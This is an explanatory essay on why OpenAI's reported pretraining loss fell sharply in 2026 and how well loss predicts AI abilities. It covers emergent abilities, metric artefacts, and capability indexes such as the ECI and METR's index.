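### A delayed scale-up

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes very little progress in scaling up pretraining after the early successes. GPT-4.5 used about ten times more compute, but OpenAI quietly retired it. Developers instead applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing base models, which made the products much better without lowering the pretraining loss.

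gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines this with a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems, applied the research it had accumulated and used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. The gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 was five or six months, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four, so there was time for another scale-up. gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

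Accumulated research could greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Patel and Han measured how much pretraining recipes improved from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections. Because the training text differed, they could not rank the models by loss on a fixed test, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations of training compute, better data cut the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

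The two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. At that rate, a developer would gain a factor of about ten between GPT-4 and late 2026 without using more compute. Using eight times more compute as well would cover even the largest total in the table above. On this rough calculation, ordinary progress is enough to explain the level OpenAI reached, and only the timing is unusual.

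There are good reasons to be cautious about that calculation. Patel and Han's budget was about 50,000 times smaller than DeepMind's for Gopher, and they expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have room for text of mixed quality. They also argue that better model designs helped mainly by making larger runs possible, because they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A comparison at a small, fixed budget misses this benefit. Their argument also implies that one engineering fix can make a large amount of delayed scaling possible.

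The catch-up account only partly fits Anthropic's record. If it is right, the break should be weaker at a company whose loss had kept falling, and METR found a weaker break at Anthropic. But a backlog at OpenAI would not explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster. Anthropic could have had a backlog too, or something else could have helped both companies.

A catch-up also affects how to interpret the steeper line. Clearing a backlog gives a one-time reduction in loss, perhaps spread over several releases. A straight line through those releases is steep, but its slope can't be used to predict the pace of improvement after the backlog is gone.

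### Help from AI systems

If AI systems were already speeding up research on pretraining, they could, unlike a backlog, make the fall in loss continue or even accelerate, because each better model would help produce the next one.

The timing makes AI assistance an unlikely cause of the break. Models that appeared around February 2026 must have come largely from research done in 2025, so only the AI systems of that year could have contributed. Pachocki places the larger effect in the future. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. AI assistance may have contributed more to the later models of 2026, but we can't separate its effect from other causes using the published losses.

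Patel and Han give a reason to expect such help to matter eventually. Many past improvements in training data came from trying a change and measuring the result, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that automated researchers could do a lot of this work.

Two earlier trend breaks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, are a reason for caution about naming AI assistance as the cause. The highest score to date began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering) appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came entirely from OpenAI. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attributed the later break to AI coding agents, but nostalgebraist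 asks why it should not be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, made a year later by a different company. The trend for the industry's best models can therefore bend when one developer changes its training method, even if nothing has changed for the others.

### Could it be a measurement artefact?

Part of the break might also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer's larger vocabulary usually produces fewer tokens, which raises the loss. If it cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide a real improvement of 0.05, or more than two years of progress at the slope before 2026, making the flat stretch look flatter than it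 was and the acceleration look larger. But a change made with GPT-4o would not explain the drop between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

Another concern is that OpenAI's held-out sample is small, as the company acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artefact, which Don't Worry About the Vase considers possible but doubtful. Because every model predicts the same sample, an unusually easy or hard batch of code would shift all the losses in the same direction and affect the differences between models much less. A small sample from one company is a bigger problem for anyone concluding that the models also improved on other kinds of text.

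The mix of training text is harder to rule out as an explanation. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from fairly dull work, such as deciding how much code to include. Raising the share of code in the training data will probably lower loss on code by more than it lowers loss on news articles or novels. The improvement on code would be real, but larger than the improvement in general. Patel and Han avoided comparing models by loss on a fixed test for this reason, but OpenAI's chart depends on that comparison. Measuring the same models' losses on several kinds of text would show how much of the fall is specific to code.

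METR also found no matching break in capability indexes. This could be because the fall in loss was partly an artefact, or it could have other causes, such as differences in how well models use long outputs.

None of these artefacts seems large enough to explain the whole break. The catch-up account explains the most with the fewest new assumptions, and a larger share of code could easily have contributed too. The public evidence can't rule out a smaller contribution from AI-assisted research.

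### What a change of slope refutes

Extending OpenAI's trend at the start of 2026 would have missed the break, predicting that the loss would fall by less than 0.02 by November when the fitted line fell by about 0.12. The straight line had fit three years of data well enough, but it depended on how often OpenAI started large pretraining runs, which no scaling law predicts. Similarly, Boyle's law relates a gas's pressure to its volume but doesn't predict when the volume will change.

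The 13 models were not all trained with the same recipe, so the break does not refute a scaling law for a fixed recipe. Refuting such a law would take models of several sizes, trained in the same way, whose losses depart from the fitted curve, and OpenAI's chart includes no such series.

Raschka would like OpenAI to plot its losses against training compute instead of release date. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as GPT-4, extra compute alone would explain the fall in loss. If they lay below it, the recipe would have improved as well, though the plot could not show whether people or AI systems had improved it. Training compute is probably at least as commercially sensitive as the loss.

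The next few models will also provide evidence. Pachocki expects important new abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate of decline since February, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that window in about five or six months. At the earlier rate, it would take about three years. The scaling law predicts the effective compute required, not the date. With α = 0.15, reaching 0.69 would take about twice the effective compute of the 0.76 model if the loss floor is zero, and about 46 times as much if the floor is 0.6.

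## How can particular abilities jump while the loss falls smoothly?

A forecast that an OpenAI model's loss will reach 0.69 doesn't specify which abilities the model will have at that loss. The emergent abilities that researchers reported in 2022 showed how hard it can be to predict abilities from loss.

### The jumps that researchers reported in 2022

The standard example is three-digit addition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, and *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how often each size added two three-digit numbers correctly.

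| Parameters in GPT-3 | Three-digit sums correct |
|---|---|
| Below 6 billion | Under 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

DeepMind's Gopher also improved sharply on the MMLU exam questions. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Google's program-writing models hardly improved on a set of programming problems as their size grew a hundredfold, then went from solving 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

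Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic called this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities paradoxical. The predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models, but it is hard to know what those models will do once people use them. The researchers' examples were harmless, but they warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way.

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. The size at which an ability appeared varied between model families. For example, arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. They also describe a mistaken forecast about Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google's later PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and the same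 general design, beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

### Averaging

Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a season's average temperature, which is easier to predict than the weather on one day. Any single task involves a tiny share of the text a model predicts, so the model's score on that task can change quickly while its average loss barely moves.

Suppose a skill matters on one token in 100,000, and acquiring it lowers a model's loss by 2 nats on each of those tokens. (A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms.) That is enough to raise the probability of the right token from 12% to 89%, but the average loss falls by only 0.00002. For a model with a loss of 2, about 0.02% more compute would lower the loss by the same amount, if we use the compute exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Even if a thousand such skills appeared at once, the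 loss would fall by only 0.02, or 1%.

A benchmark for the skill contains only the relevant tokens, so its score could go from poor to nearly perfect. Averaging therefore explains why a jump on the benchmark isn't visible in the loss curve, but not why the skill jumps.

### Compounding

Many tasks require every step to be right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a task of k steps with probability p^k.

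| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 95% | 82% |

The model's accuracy on each step rises by 19 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while its success on the 20-step task rises by about 80 points. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost one over a short part of that training.

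Longer tasks also need more scale before success on them rises. Since p = e^(−loss), where the loss is measured per step, the success rate on k steps is e^(−k × loss). A 20-step task therefore needs one-twentieth the loss per step to match the success rate of a one-step task. If the loss per step falls as scale to the power −α, a k-step task needs k^(1/α) times the scale of a one-step task to reach the same success rate, a factor that *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) also derives. With α = 0.5, the 20-step task needs 400 times the scale.

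A small test makes the curve look even sharper. A model that answers 1% of questions correctly on average scores zero on about 37% of 100-question tests, and a researcher who sees a zero may conclude that the model lacks the ability altogether.

Compounding accounts for only part of GPT-3's improvement at addition. If an answer needs three correct digits, and the model gets each one right independently, then 8% of sums correct implies 43% accuracy per digit, and 80% implies 93%. That is still a steep rise for a 13-fold increase in parameters. The calculation is rough, because carrying makes the digits depend on one another, but it suggests that jumps on short tasks need further explanation.

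### Many small steps

Each skill might also arrive abruptly, as in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. Suppose a model acquires 1,000 skills, each suddenly and at a different scale, and each lowers the loss by 0.001. The loss falls by 1.0 in total, in steps too small to see on a chart. The chart would look the same if all 1,000 skills improved together gradually, so telling the two cases apart requires data on individual tokens.

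In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at a particular model size, but on most tokens it fell gradually. Michaud and colleagues call the abrupt tokens monogenic and the gradual ones polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or on many, and found a continuous range between the two.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" uses only one Pythia training run per model size, so a sudden drop in loss on a single token could be noise. Only repeated runs with different random seeds would show whether the drop is real. The paper also acknowledges that treating the whole process as smooth may be simpler than assuming that most tokens depend on many hidden steps. If the steps do exist, a benchmark score should rise abruptly when the skills it needs come close together in the order of learning, and gradually when they are spread out.

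Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for steps in learning that a smooth loss curve hides. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose losses changed at similar times. The groups corresponded to digit positions. They then split the change in each example's loss into contributions from separate directions in parameter space, and grouped the examples again within each direction. The second grouping also picked out the examples that involve carrying a digit, which the first had not separated out. They found interpretable groups in English text as well.

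Some smooth curves therefore hide sudden changes. But the method looks for these changes along directions chosen for their high curvature, so finding some doesn't show that most gradual improvement consists of them.

### Does the choice of metric create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the reported jumps resulted from how researchers scored the answers. Most of these cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics. Exact string match gives a point only if the whole answer is right, and multiple-choice grade gives one only if the right option gets the highest probability.

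Neither metric gives credit for partial progress. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.31 scores zero, but moving 0.02 from the wrong option to the right one would earn full marks. *Finite Certificates* proves that, in general, a score with a threshold can jump while the underlying quantity rises by arbitrarily small steps. But a whole benchmark jumps this way only if many of its questions cross their thresholds at about the same scale. Otherwise the individual jumps average out, as they do in the loss.

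Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways.

- They gave GPT-3 models of different sizes two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy seemed to jump on longer answers. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly with size.
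- They generated more test questions for the same tasks. Even the smallest models then turned out to do better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as compounding predicts.
- They took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade and scored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities given to the options. The jumps disappeared.
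- They created jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One kind of network compressed photographs and reconstructed them, and its average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the count shot up.

They also suspected that some jumps were due to chance. BIG-Bench combines about 220 tasks with some 40 metrics and 10 model families, which gives close to 90,000 curves, and a few of those will bend sharply by luck.

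Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that language models cannot have any. They could query GPT-3 but not PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they did not test several of the best-known cases.

### Success is what users and attackers need

The main reply is that the finding about metrics is correct but does not make the jumps unimportant. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so an answer of 37 is no more useful than −2.591, even though it may be closer.

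Similarly, if breaking into a computer network takes 20 steps, an intruder who completes 19 usually hasn't achieved their goal. However, low success rates may matter more to an attacker than to an ordinary user. A tool that works 1% of the time is useless for bookkeeping, but someone who can easily retry 100 times, with independent results, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For such tasks, a model can become dangerous while its success curve still looks flat.

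A smooth metric is useful to forecasters if it helps them predict when a strict metric will jump. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for this reason, along with large test sets when only a strict metric will do. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute would be very significant, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could predict exact-match scores. He and his colleagues had already found, on six BIG-Bench tasks, that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose accuracy stayed near chance, but this did not let them predict where accuracy would rise sharply. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that Schaeffer's paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will rise abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

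Forecasting from the steps also requires knowing the steps. They are easy to identify for addition, but for many real tasks, as Windows on Theory notes, we may not know how to divide the work into simpler parts until someone or something has done it. A developer could then predict its next model's loss precisely and still be unable to list the tasks the model will solve that a predecessor trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

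### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some abilities still jump when researchers measure them with continuous scores. Wei gives the example of a BIG-Bench task in transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss has a sharp kink as models grow. He also cites tasks on which larger models do worse for several sizes before their scores rise sharply. A continuous score can smooth out a jump, but it is unlikely to make a fall followed by a rise easy to extrapolate.

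Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of guessing on four options, until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The average probability that the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, showed the same threshold.

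The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues' account would suggest, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement did not come from knowing the answers. Suppose a model knows nothing and puts 70% on one of four options at random, with 10% on each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, the score improves to 0.75, though in both cases it gives the correct option 25% on average. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly because a model is becoming less overconfident, and some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have happened this way.

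Du and colleagues found that scores stayed at the level of chance up to a threshold, then rose gradually rather than jumping. A forecaster with data only from the flat part of the curve would still have missed the rise. Du and colleagues used continuous metrics on the two sets of exam questions but not on the mathematical word problems, which showed a similar threshold. Compounding is a more likely cause of the threshold in the word problems.

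Other work has found abrupt changes within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and the vocabulary a model used, changed abruptly at the same time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations.

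Even an abrupt fall in the loss can have a gradual cause. Windows on Theory describes networks that learn to tell whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even. Their error and loss both drop suddenly, but the connections to the relevant bits strengthen more gradually beforehand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises researchers who suspect an emergent ability to look for internal measures that change before the visible jump, and to try continuous scores and different prompts.

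### A sudden drop in the loss itself

Researchers studying how a model learns grammar saw sudden changes in the loss, in a structure inside the network and in an ability, one after another. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Like other transformers, BERT contains attention heads, components that select which other words to draw on when processing a given word. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as the link between a noun and its adjective or between a noun and its verb.

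The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of this window, the attention heads abruptly began to follow grammatical links. Their match with the true sentence structure then levelled off while the loss kept falling. After that, the model's score on BLiMP improved sharply. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. Three runs from different random starting values followed the same timetable, and the transitions remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous metrics.

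To test whether the internal structure caused the ability, they added a penalty to the training objective for attending to grammatical neighbours. A model trained with this penalty throughout did not develop the more complex grammatical abilities. Rewarding attention to grammatical neighbours throughout training helped at first but produced a worse model later. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model than normal training, although the advantage faded in longer runs. The grammatical heads therefore seem necessary for complex grammar, but they also compete with other useful ways of predicting words.

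Krakauer and colleagues treat this syntax result as a candidate for real emergence, partly because the new structure seems to allow a simpler description of the network. The evidence for that is mixed, because Chen and colleagues' measures of the network's complexity fell steeply just before the grammatical heads formed, rose until the grammatical ability appeared, and then fell again.

The drop is visible in the loss because grammar matters for many words. A skill that saves 1 nat on a fifth of all tokens lowers the loss by 0.2, which is 10,000 times the effect of the rare skill in the averaging example. Most abilities that interest forecasters are more like the rare skill.

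The result concerns one model as it trains, whereas Wei and colleagues' emergent abilities appear when we compare finished models of different sizes. The drop came within the first 3% of a planned million steps, so a scaling curve drawn from the final losses of many such models could be smooth even if every one of them had gone through it. The curve could also be smooth because its component losses fall gradually, as they do for most of Pythia's tokens. We therefore can't tell from a smooth total whether its parts are smooth. To learn how a particular ability grows, we have to measure it at several scales, with a score fine enough to register progress while the success rate is still close to zero.

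## How well does loss predict what a model can do?

A forecaster could use loss to rank models, to predict a broad index of ability, or to predict a specific ability, such as breaking into a computer network. Researchers have good evidence that loss helps with ranking, mixed evidence about the index, and very little evidence about specific abilities.

### Ranking base models

In 2022, researchers compared perplexity with scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, the source of many reports of emergent abilities. They tested in-context learning, in which a model works out what to do from a few examples in its prompt. Perplexity predicted the scores well for models of all sizes, and better than size or training compute did. In complexity science terms, perplexity came close to screening off the other two. Once we know a model's perplexity, knowing its parameter count seems to add little.

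In 2024, Gadre and colleagues used the link between loss and test scores to predict scores before a large training run. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted one formula that predicts loss from a model's size and data, and another that predicts average error on a set of standard tests from loss. By combining the two, they predicted the average error of two large runs from experiments that took about a twentieth of the compute.

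They forecast an average over many tests, and single tests are harder to predict. In 2024, researchers who studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks identified one cause. The loss depends only on the probability that a model gives to the right answer, but its mark also depends on the probability it gives to each wrong answer. The numbers below are invented.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
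|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Loss on the right option | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

A larger model can have a lower loss and still get a multiple-choice question wrong. To forecast its score on that question, we would need a scaling law for the wrong option as well as the right one. Over thousands of questions, many such cases cancel out, which helps explain why an average score follows the loss more closely than the score on a single question does.

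A theorem from 2026 shows that if a transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which its perplexity is very low but its prediction is wrong. This is possible because perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens. Suppose that a model reads a 1,000-token calculation, gives 999 of the tokens a probability of 0.999 and gives the correct final digit a probability of 0.01. Its loss is 0.0056 and its perplexity is 1.006, close to the perfect value of 1, but it gets the answer wrong. The theorem does not show that such sequences are common, so it is a weak objection to ranking models by their loss on millions of tokens.

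In practice the ranking has long held up. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A benchmark stops being useful when every new model scores close to 100%, but loss can still fall. Raschka stresses that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, and finds it fascinating that loss still correlates so well with how capable models seem in use.

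### A single number for ability

To compare loss with ability in general, researchers need a measure of general ability, such as the ECI, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. The index combines its benchmarks by item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

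P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model answers correctly half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher. Researchers estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of results. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this lets them score a model that has taken only some of the tests.

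Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, so the zero and the size of a point are conventions, as they are for IQ. A model at 150 isn't 15% more able than one at 130, and a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale may not be the same improvement as one at the top.

### Nineteen open-weight models

The most direct test of loss against the ECI uses open-weight models, because outsiders can download them and measure their loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) covers 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. These were all the reasoning models with an ECI score and an available base model, except one that was too large for the available machine.

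Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after all the models' training data ended, so none of them could have memorised it, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula to predict each model's ECI score from that loss and the finished model's release date. Together, loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

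The formula gives a rise of 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two companies start from base models with the same loss and one releases its finished model a year later, that model should score about 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52% of that pace (35% to 75%) could be achieved without any fall in loss. A falling loss could account for the remaining 6.4 points a year.

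Even with an R² of 0.90, a typical prediction would miss by about 2.5 points if the scores in the sample had a standard deviation of 8. That is not much worse than the uncertainty in the index, since Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1 with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. But the sample covers a 125-fold range of model sizes, and it is easier to tell an 8-billion-parameter model from a trillion-parameter one than to tell apart two models of the same size. The formula also describes models that had already appeared, and nobody has yet shown how well it would have predicted the next ones.

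The release date in the formula stands for everything that improved over those 18 months apart from the loss. That includes better reinforcement learning, longer chains of reasoning, and possibly training aimed at the benchmarks. Ivanov doesn't know whether the 52% would apply to the leading companies' closed models. When Ivanov restricted the sample, for instance to one developer's models, the estimate moved more, but 52% stayed within the error bars each time.

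One doubt about OpenAI's record is that OpenAI measured loss only on code, and newer models train on more code. Ivanov's study helps address this. Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each made from three datasets. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture hardly changed the result. Losses on individual datasets agreed less well, so a developer who publishes loss on a single source of text gives a noisier signal.

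### The same loss with very different scores

Loss is most clearly misleading for closed models. Kaplan compared several of them in Anthropic's response to OpenAI, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, tabulates the figures. The scores are on the AECI, a variant of the index with values close to Epoch AI's own.

| OpenAI model | Loss of its base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
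| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Ranking the four models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, although it scores 12 points below o3. The ranking is wrong only because the table mixes models with very different post-training. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and a higher score than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model.

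Anthropic's models show the same pattern. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

The longest such stretch runs from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 an ECI score of 152, some 25 points above GPT-4o's score in the table. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI made almost no progress for nearly three years. Don't Worry About the Vase also points to similar losses for GPT-4.5 and the much later GPT-5.5.

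These gains are faster than Ivanov's formula predicts. GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart, so a rise of 6.9 points a year would have added about 6 points, not 22. The gap is partly because Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the arrival of reasoning models produced a one-off jump in ability as well as a faster trend, and the step from GPT-4o to o3 includes that jump. But o1 and o3 are both reasoning models, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher after four months (4.4 points on Epoch AI's version). Ability at a fixed loss may therefore grow faster at the leading companies than among open-weight models, at least while a new training method is still immature.

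### What post-training adds

Post-training cannot change the loss of the base model, but it can raise a model's success rate in two ways.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue any text as its author might have. Given a hard mathematics problem, a base model may continue with a plausible wrong answer or with another problem, because both are common in its training text. It may also produce a correct solution in one attempt out of 20. Reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that pass a check, which makes them more frequent. If the success rate rises from 5% to 80%, the product is very different, although the base model could already produce every step.

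Post-training can also teach a model to make good use of a long answer. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time completes the task on only 36% of attempts. If it learns to reread its work and fixes half of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 97.5% and it completes the task on 60% of attempts. If it fixes four out of five, it completes the task on 82%. Loss is an average over single tokens in text that somebody else wrote, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find and fix errors in its own writing.

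Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which affects which abilities stop tracking the loss. Epoch AI studied four measures of progress, fitting eight kinds of curve to each and testing how well they predicted data not yet included in the fit. Progress on three of the four sped up when reasoning models arrived, and those models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. The three were the ECI, a mathematics index, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete half the time. All three depend heavily on programming and mathematics.

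The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. On WeirdML, models must write working code in at most five attempts without outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. The evidence is limited, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. If the pattern is real, the gap between loss and ability varies by skill, so a single correction for post-training won't work for every skill.

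### Why the loss trend broke and the indexes did not

In the years before 2026 when loss was flat, ability still rose. In February 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but the ECI showed no change in trend. Neither did the METR Capability Index (MCI), which is based on METR's own tests of skills relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

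Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, offered an explanation in a short note on 5 December 2026. According to Techkoll, they think a model's benchmark scores depend on both its base loss and how effectively it uses many output tokens. Using tokens better can raise scores while the loss barely changes. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and the ECI and the MCI both let a model write as much as it needs. On this account, scores rose before 2026 mainly because models used long outputs better, and afterwards mainly because their base models improved, so scores kept rising at about the same rate. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, and notes of this type get less review than its research reports.

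We can roughly estimate how much the hypothesis requires. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best models gain 16.6 ECI points a year. Suppose that after February 2026 all of that gain came from loss falling at 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain estimated. Each 0.01 fall in loss would then add about 1.1 points. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, falling loss would have added only 2.3 points a year, and better use of tokens the other 14.3. So even on the assumption most favorable to the hypothesis, gains from better use of tokens would have had to stop almost completely just as pretraining sped up.

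The table of OpenAI models makes the difficulty worse. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, or 3.6 points for each 0.01. At that rate, a loss falling by 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, far more than any index shows. Two models are too few to estimate a slope reliably, and some of GPT-4.5's advantage may have come from better post-training. Still, the hypothesis holds only if the same fall in loss now adds far fewer points.

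Other explanations could share the load:

- A frontier index takes the best score from any company. In the account by nostalgebraist, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI on the ECI, so a break at OpenAI need not appear in the industry's best scores.
- The newest models may pass most of the tests in an index, which would make large gains look small. METR's researchers say that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.
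- Post-training may need time to catch up with a better base model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its first reasoning models, whose base loss was about the same, came 18 months later.

If METR's hypothesis is right, a test that allows only short answers with no written working should follow the loss more closely than the ECI does and show a break in early 2026. If the delay in post-training is the main cause, the indexes should start rising faster during 2027. Neither result is available yet.

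### Abilities marked on the loss axis

In Pachocki's article, OpenAI goes further than linking loss to an overall score. It places particular abilities at particular values of the loss.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Ability placed there | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.91 | Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing | Already observed |
| Below 0.80 | Cybersecurity and mathematics | Already observed |
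| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking mathematics | Already observed |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Important new abilities | Forecast |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on this axis (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). On this view, labels added after the event describe abilities but don't forecast them.

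The record supports Yudkowsky on this. Where the labels belong also depends on what we count as having the ability. Mathematics is placed below 0.80, but progress on Epoch AI's mathematics index had already sped up with the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's had base losses of about 0.90. Chain-of-thought reasoning is placed near 0.91, which is about GPT-4's loss, but o1 was far better at it than GPT-4 with practically the same loss. These milestones are best understood as a rough minimum standard for the base model, at which it is good enough for post-training to bring the ability out. We can't predict from them how much post-training that will take or when somebody will do it.

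The disagreement is older than OpenAI's chart. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a forum discussion, one participant was unimpressed because ordinary progress would have reached the same point within a year or two. Another replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard test text, and that people were impressed by abilities that this score did not indicate.

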